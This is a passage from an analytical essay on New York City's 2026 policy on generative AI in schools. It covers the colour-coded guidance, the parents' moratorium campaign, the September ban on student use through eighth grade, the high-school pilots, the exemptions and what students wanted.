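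The announcement named a third partner, the Data Privacy Working Group of the Panel for Educational Policy, the city's school board. The group had advised on earlier privacy policies but not on the language of the AI guidance, a point on which Chalkbeat corrected its story. BetaNYC says the department did not allow the group to comment before the release. In the announcement, one of the group's members praised the guidance and said the department had partnered with parents in developing it, so there had probably been some discussion. But the claim of "close partnership" was misleading, because the group had not advised on the text.

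The department then took comments for 45 days through a short survey, webinars and events. It invited "families, educators, and school leaders" to respond, so students could answer as part of a family but were not invited as students. The department received about 6,500 comments, according to BetaNYC. It does not appear to have published a breakdown, so it is unclear how many came from students.

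The guidance sorted uses of AI by colour:

| Colour | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Approved | Brainstorming lesson plans, scheduling, drafting routine messages |
| Yellow | A trained professional must review the output before anyone uses it with students | Finding trends in student data, translating for bilingual learners, adapting materials for students with disabilities |
| Red | Forbidden | Grading, discipline, counselling, crisis intervention, writing special education plans |

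The red rules were clear, and most of them remain. The yellow rules drew the most criticism. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, a campaign group, objected that most real uses of AI fell into the yellow tier, where the guidance left decisions to teachers "without giving them clear direction". Suppose a science teacher uses AI to translate a worksheet into Haitian Creole, which nobody at the school reads. She is a trained professional but can't tell whether the translation is right, so she could reasonably read the rule as either allowing or forbidding her to use it.

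Two of the three yellow examples concern bilingual learners and students with disabilities, so the vaguest rules applied to students whom AI could help a lot but whom its mistakes could also seriously harm. The department's process for vetting products didn't help teachers much either, because it covered privacy and security but had no guidelines yet for checking whether a product was biased or helped students learn. The guidance also left open whether students could use AI for homework, the question many teachers most wanted answered.

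### The parents' campaign

The petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* had been circulating since October 2025. On behalf of "parents, educators, advocates, community members, and environmentalists", it asked the city to sign no new contracts for products with AI and to pause any such products that students already used or that mined their data. It had about 1,500 signatures when the guidance came out. Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* reports that it had more than 2,200 by an April rally at City Hall, where the protesters included some students. The total later passed 4,000.

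A plan for a selective, AI-themed high school gave the campaign a more immediate target. The city withdrew the plan days before the school board met, but more than 100 people still came to the meeting to demand a moratorium. Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC* reports that students were among the crowd and that the meeting lasted nearly seven hours. *Parents fought off an AI high school in Lower Manhattan* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that in November the city instead proposed expanding a popular Lower Manhattan middle school into a high school with open admissions.

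In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council asked for a two-year pause. Councilwoman Alexa Avilés had drafted their letter with education advocates, according to ArcaMax. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) summarises their complaints as too little engagement with parents and teachers and too little protection for students' data. A spokesperson for the current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, told News 12 that the previous administration had "hit the gas on AI without genuine family engagement". Samuels had issued the March guidance, although most of the work on it was done before he and Mamdani took office. The department had promised final guidance by June but missed that deadline, citing the number of comments and a "shifting national conversation".

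Unlike the student groups in earlier sections, the campaigners had to persuade only one person, because New York's mayor controls the schools. This made their task much simpler, though MORE-UFT, a teachers' caucus in the coalition, calls mayoral control undemocratic. Many of the campaigners were also the mayor's political allies. At one rally, a speaker from the technology group of the city's Democratic Socialists, Mamdani's own organisation, complained that the "top-down rollout" broke his promise to give New Yorkers a seat in the room.

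Madaio's warning that participation favours communities with time and standing applies here. Few parents who work nights can sit through a seven-hour meeting, and famous supporters brought the campaign publicity. Farfan (2026), in *Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools*, lists the photographer Nan Goldin among the artists who signed a letter in June. But the campaign also had less prominent supporters, and its concerns went beyond screens. In Class Size Matters' *Parents, teachers, students and advocates rally at City Hall*, Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, the president of a local parent council, speaks as the mother of Afro-Latine children and says that AI "racially profiles, surveils and produces racist feedback". Several of these councils, which represent parents in each school district, passed resolutions for a moratorium.

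No published figures show the race, income or first language of the people who signed the petition or testified. Campaigners often spoke about underrepresented students. For example, the blog NYC Public School Parents (2025) singled out students of colour, homeless students and those from low-income families in its warning about AI's environmental effects. This is evidence of the campaigners' concerns, but it doesn't show that these students or their families took part.

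### Products without names

The department told parents that non-disclosure agreements with vendors prevented it from naming the AI products their children used, according to BetaNYC, even though a city report on algorithmic tools had already named seven of them. At a council hearing in June, officials said they were still working out what schools were using. Councilman Eric Dinowitz responded with a bill to require a yearly report on approved AI tools and another to require quarterly reports on data breaches, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium* (2026).

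Some of this was ignorance, because vendors add AI to products that schools already own. Microsoft, for example, put chatbots into its office software after the city had signed the contract. Principals can also make small purchases themselves. But the department had surveyed schools about their use of AI, and Chalkbeat reports that officials repeatedly declined to release the results.

The secrecy continued when the city began to restrict AI. On 2 September, Mamdani announced that schools would drop more than 38 products or switch off their AI features. He did not publish a list, but said that "the specifics of those tools will be sent out". Reporters obtained the list after more than a month of requests, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list included popular reading and mathematics curriculums, tests and a chatbot that the department had developed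 itself. Several companies said their products did not contain the kind of AI the policy prohibits and that they did not know why the city had listed them.

The department replied that it was restricting particular features, not necessarily whole products, as officials had said in September. It was working with companies to see which features they could turn off. That is reasonable, but if officials had published the list with the announcement, the companies could have disputed it before term started, and teachers would have known which lessons to change.

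Pupils in 222 of the city's schools read aloud to Amira, a digital reading tutor. Parents objected that it collected recordings of their children's voices without asking families. Councilman Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. At the press conference, Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, confirmed that Amira's AI would be turned off. She did not say whether Amira would keep recording children, so parents could not tell whether the announcement resolved their objection to the recordings.

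Nobody seems to have measured how much the secrecy damaged trust, and many of those who complained about it already opposed AI in schools. Their distrust of the department was still warranted, because it had told parents it could not name products that appeared in another city report, and it had withheld a survey that would have shown how much it knew.

### The September rules

The policy of 2 September bans students from using generative AI directly, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, for the 2026–27 school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The policy also bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade.

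High-school students have to take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. They may use AI in career programmes such as computer science, and some of them may use it in five pilots:

| Tool | Subject | What it does | Limit for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | English | Helps with close reading and use of evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Mathematics | Coaches students step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week |
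| Brisk Teaching | Chosen by the teacher | Gives guided practice on a text or video | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Several | Runs applications for particular assignments and has students check AI output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Several | Guides projects on community problems | One period a week |

The pilots can take at most 50,000 students, or about 17% of those in high school, and at most five classes per school. Reaching 50,000 would be hard because it would take about 333 high schools, assuming each class had 30 students and no student joined more than one pilot. Any high school can apply, and officials choose among the applicants.

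Mamdani said none of the five programs was a chatbot, but Gould (2026) reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that some include chatbots to help with reading, mathematics and grammar. The mayor may have meant only that they were not general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, but parents deciding whether to worry about a pilot would want to know if it includes a chatbot of any kind.

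*New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that Los Angeles, which has the country's second-largest school system, announced its own moratorium on student use of AI the same week. The two cities had also changed their policies at around the same time before. According to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, weeks before New York, and was considering a more permissive policy by the following August.

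This coincidence makes it harder to say how much New York's campaigners achieved. Councilwoman Rita Joseph gave them full credit at the press conference: "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened." The sequence of events supports her claim, as does how much the policy changed between the March guidance and the September ban. But a city with a different mayor and council moved the same way in the same week, so the national mood probably helped. The campaigners also got less than the two years without AI in every grade that they had wanted. Asked why he had chosen one year, Mamdani said the city would study the results and could extend the policy.

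### Who asked for the exemptions

Students with disabilities and multilingual learners, two of the groups most likely to lose from a blanket ban, may still use technology that supports them. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) quotes Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, who said technology benefits both groups and warned that "we shouldn't throw that out".

The exemptions do not seem to have come from the campaign, since the council letter's central demand was a pause on all AI in schools except lessons about its risks. At the press conference, transcribed in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mamdani said some exemptions followed from state law on what schools must provide. Two state legislators who welcomed the exemptions also had reasons to care about them. Jo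 Anne Simon used to teach deaf students, and Robert Carroll had proposed a similar policy for the whole state.

Samuels said schools could allow technology that helps students communicate with their parents, which the department had heard about "in engagement." Families may have influenced this, but he did not say who had raised it. No official named a group of disabled or multilingual students that had asked for an exemption or commented on a draft.

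That may be why the examples are so uncontroversial. Brady mentioned eye-tracking software that lets students with severe cerebral palsy type, and said those students would be exempt from the policy's limits on screen time. But eye-tracking is not generative AI, so the example doesn't show what the exemption from the AI ban permits. Her example for English learners was an app that translates between students, teachers and parents. A twelve-year-old with dyslexia might want AI to shorten a chapter, and a classmate who arrived from Ecuador last year might want it to explain a word problem in Spanish. Either use could count as support or as the kind of tutoring the city has banned. Brady said schools could settle further requests for students with disabilities with the person who coordinates their support plans, but she described no similar procedure for multilingual learners.

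The pilots are also limited to general education classes. This seems to leave out students taught in separate special education classes, so the city may learn little about how the tools work for them.

### The case for the pause and the case against it

Mamdani's main argument was that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary or middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. Samuels added that children learn by struggling with hard problems, and that they don't learn when software removes the struggle. Kelly Clancy, the founder of Parents for AI Caution, had argued in March that the city should have to show why AI was better for her children than a traditional classroom.

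The Turkish experiment supports part of this, but only the ordinary chatbot harmed learning, not the tutor that gave hints, and the students were older than those the moratorium covers. The experiment is therefore a better reason to keep ordinary chatbots out of high-school mathematics than to ban every AI tutor in sixth grade. For younger children, the pause rests mostly on caution, which is a respectable basis for a policy when a mistake could affect 600,000 children and a year without a reading tutor is unlikely to do most of them lasting harm.

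The ban could hurt poorer pupils more, because pupils must stop getting feedback directly from AI software and families who can't pay for a human tutor have fewer ways to replace it. Richard Buery, who heads the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, said that teachers were using AI to give faster feedback and to make lessons that parents could use at home. He wrongly described the ban as "without exceptions", since teachers may still use AI for planning. Others who favour teaching with AI told Gould that schools were the safest place for children to learn about it.

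The strongest practical objection to the ban is that it ends supervised use of AI at school, while students can still use it unsupervised at home. When a reporter raised cheating at the press conference, Samuels said schools would need parents' help. The department says students who cheat with AI should face the same consequences as for plagiarism, up to suspension, and Samuels promised clearer "detection mechanisms". The official announcement does not mention false accusations or appeals.

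Enforcement depends on school staff, who have the least time for it. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, complained that schools might have to work out for themselves whether their software complied. A company can add an AI feature in an overnight update, and teachers would learn about it at the same time as their pupils.

The campaigners attacked the policy from the other side. Clancy called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry, and in October the coalition started another petition, AIM for NYC's *Cancel the High School Pilots*, which says that high-school students are "not guinea pigs for big tech". In November, about 50 people protested outside Google's New York offices. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), a sympathetic account, reports that they were angry that Google planned to disable search for schools that shut off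 its AI features. If so, schools that use Google's "on/off" control to turn off AI will also lose search, and the city, which has banned AI for younger pupils, will have to accept that loss or find another search engine.

### What the students wanted

Most of the evidence about New York's students comes from three teenagers whom Gould interviewed for *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (2026). Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old senior, belongs to the parents' coalition, which also admits educators and students. Sika Agbkou and Yelani Joseph, both juniors, are active in the New York Civil Liberties Union's Teen Activist Project. Students from both organisations have testified at school board meetings and council hearings.

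Hayes agreed with the parents that the September rules did not go far enough. They said it was good to have some regulation, but they were circulating a petition to remove all AI from schools. They shared the parents' worries about the environment and about what AI does to thinking, and they also worried about art, because they love to draw. When the school displayed an AI-generated poster of its mascot, a hawk, in September, Hayes pinned a note beneath it for objectors to sign. "I got a lot of signatures," they said, and the poster came down. This was a small victory, but few of the projects in earlier sections had such a clear result.

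The parents' petition was about products that pupils use or that collect their data, but the students Gould interviewed were at least as concerned about how teachers use AI. Agbkou said that one of her computer science teachers used AI to write end-of-lesson questions for students, although students could not use it. "I feel like teachers are not being held to the same standards as students," she said. Joseph described the AI-generated captions on slides about reproductive health as "genuine gibberish". The moratorium permits teachers to use AI for planning, so neither teacher had necessarily broken a rule.

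Teachers can have good reasons to use AI for lecture notes, or for quizzes that students must answer without it. Joseph's complaint is harder to dismiss because it is about quality. A student who wants to learn about pregnancy needs captions that make sense, whether a person or AI wrote them.

The students also talked about false accusations. Two years earlier, a teacher had accused Agbkou of using AI on an essay, and her father used the document's editing history to show that she had written it. "I don't feel like I gave any reason not to trust me," she said. Joseph objected that teachers check students' work with AI detectors that are often wrong. Several students said that trust between students and teachers had declined since ChatGPT appeared. The city has responded to the parents' main fears with a ban and a review of vendors. It has responded to the students' complaints by offering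 better detection, which could help students like Agbkou if it is accurate but would otherwise lead to more accusations.

Officials told Gould they would look into any reports of teachers breaking the limits. But the students would not name their schools to a reporter because they feared trouble with teachers and administrators. Students with that fear will probably not file complaints with the department that runs their schools. An anonymous channel and a published list of the AI tools each school uses would help.

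Three activists can't speak for the city's high-school students, and Agbkou did not claim to. She thought students were split about evenly between those who were glad to have less work and those who were concerned. National polls also show a split. In February, the Pew Research Center found that most teenagers used chatbots for help with school, and that more expected AI to affect their own futures for the better than for the worse. In April, Gallup reported that their excitement and hope about AI were falling and their anger was rising. Neither poll was about New York's policy, and nobody seems to have polled the city's students about it.

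Officials heard from other students at the Brooklyn school where Mamdani announced the policy. Simon reported that these students, who had been testing the pilot programs, wanted to think critically and did not want AI to give them the answer. This matches what students elsewhere have said about AI tutors, and it suggests that some would accept the pilots that Hayes wants to abolish. But Simon was speaking for them, and no student gave a speech that morning, though the mayor, the chancellor and five other politicians did. The announcement also does not specify whether a student can refuse if her class joins a pilot, a right that the STUDENTS FIRST Act would give her.

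### The Technology in Schools Coalition

The city has promised students a part in the next decision. Its new Technology in Schools Coalition will assess the moratorium and the pilots during the school year, then publish a report with recommendations. The mayor's office says the coalition's members include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, unions and experts.

Only two members, Carroll and Julie Samuels, have identified themselves in the official announcement. Carroll chairs the State Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology. Samuels heads Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies and wants students to have more time with AI career tools than the policy allows. By early December 2026, the city did not appear to have published any findings, a full list of members, the number of students or how it had chosen them. The coalition may have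 met privately, but students outside it had no obvious way to find out who represented them.

It can only recommend. The mayor can ignore the report, and the announcement doesn't require him to explain why, so Arnstein would call this placation. Students are still better placed than they were in March, when the department's advisers included Google and OpenAI but, as far as its announcement shows, no students. The policy expires after one year, so a decision is due in 2027, and Mamdani has said that student feedback will help shape it.

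How the city chose the students could strongly affect which views it heard. Students from the Teen Activist Project would probably press for limits on teachers, while those from career programmes might ask for more AI. Neither source would be likely to include a disabled student from a special education class, a recent immigrant or someone a teacher had wrongly accused. The city could still reserve places for these groups and fill them by lottery.

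The coalition will probably have only limited evidence to judge. The pilots had not started in early October, and in November protesters were still asking the mayor to cancel them. If one began in February, a student who used Quill for the full 15 minutes a week would have spent four hours with it after 16 weeks, which is very little time to change anyone's reading. The city also has no published record of how much AI schools used before the ban, so it can't easily tell what the ban changed. And because schools apply for the pilots, those that take part may already be more interested in AI, or better equipped for it, than the rest. A lottery among the applicants would have given the city similar schools to compare. Without better data, the coalition will have to rely heavily on what its members have seen in classrooms, and only its student members will have experienced the lessons as pupils.
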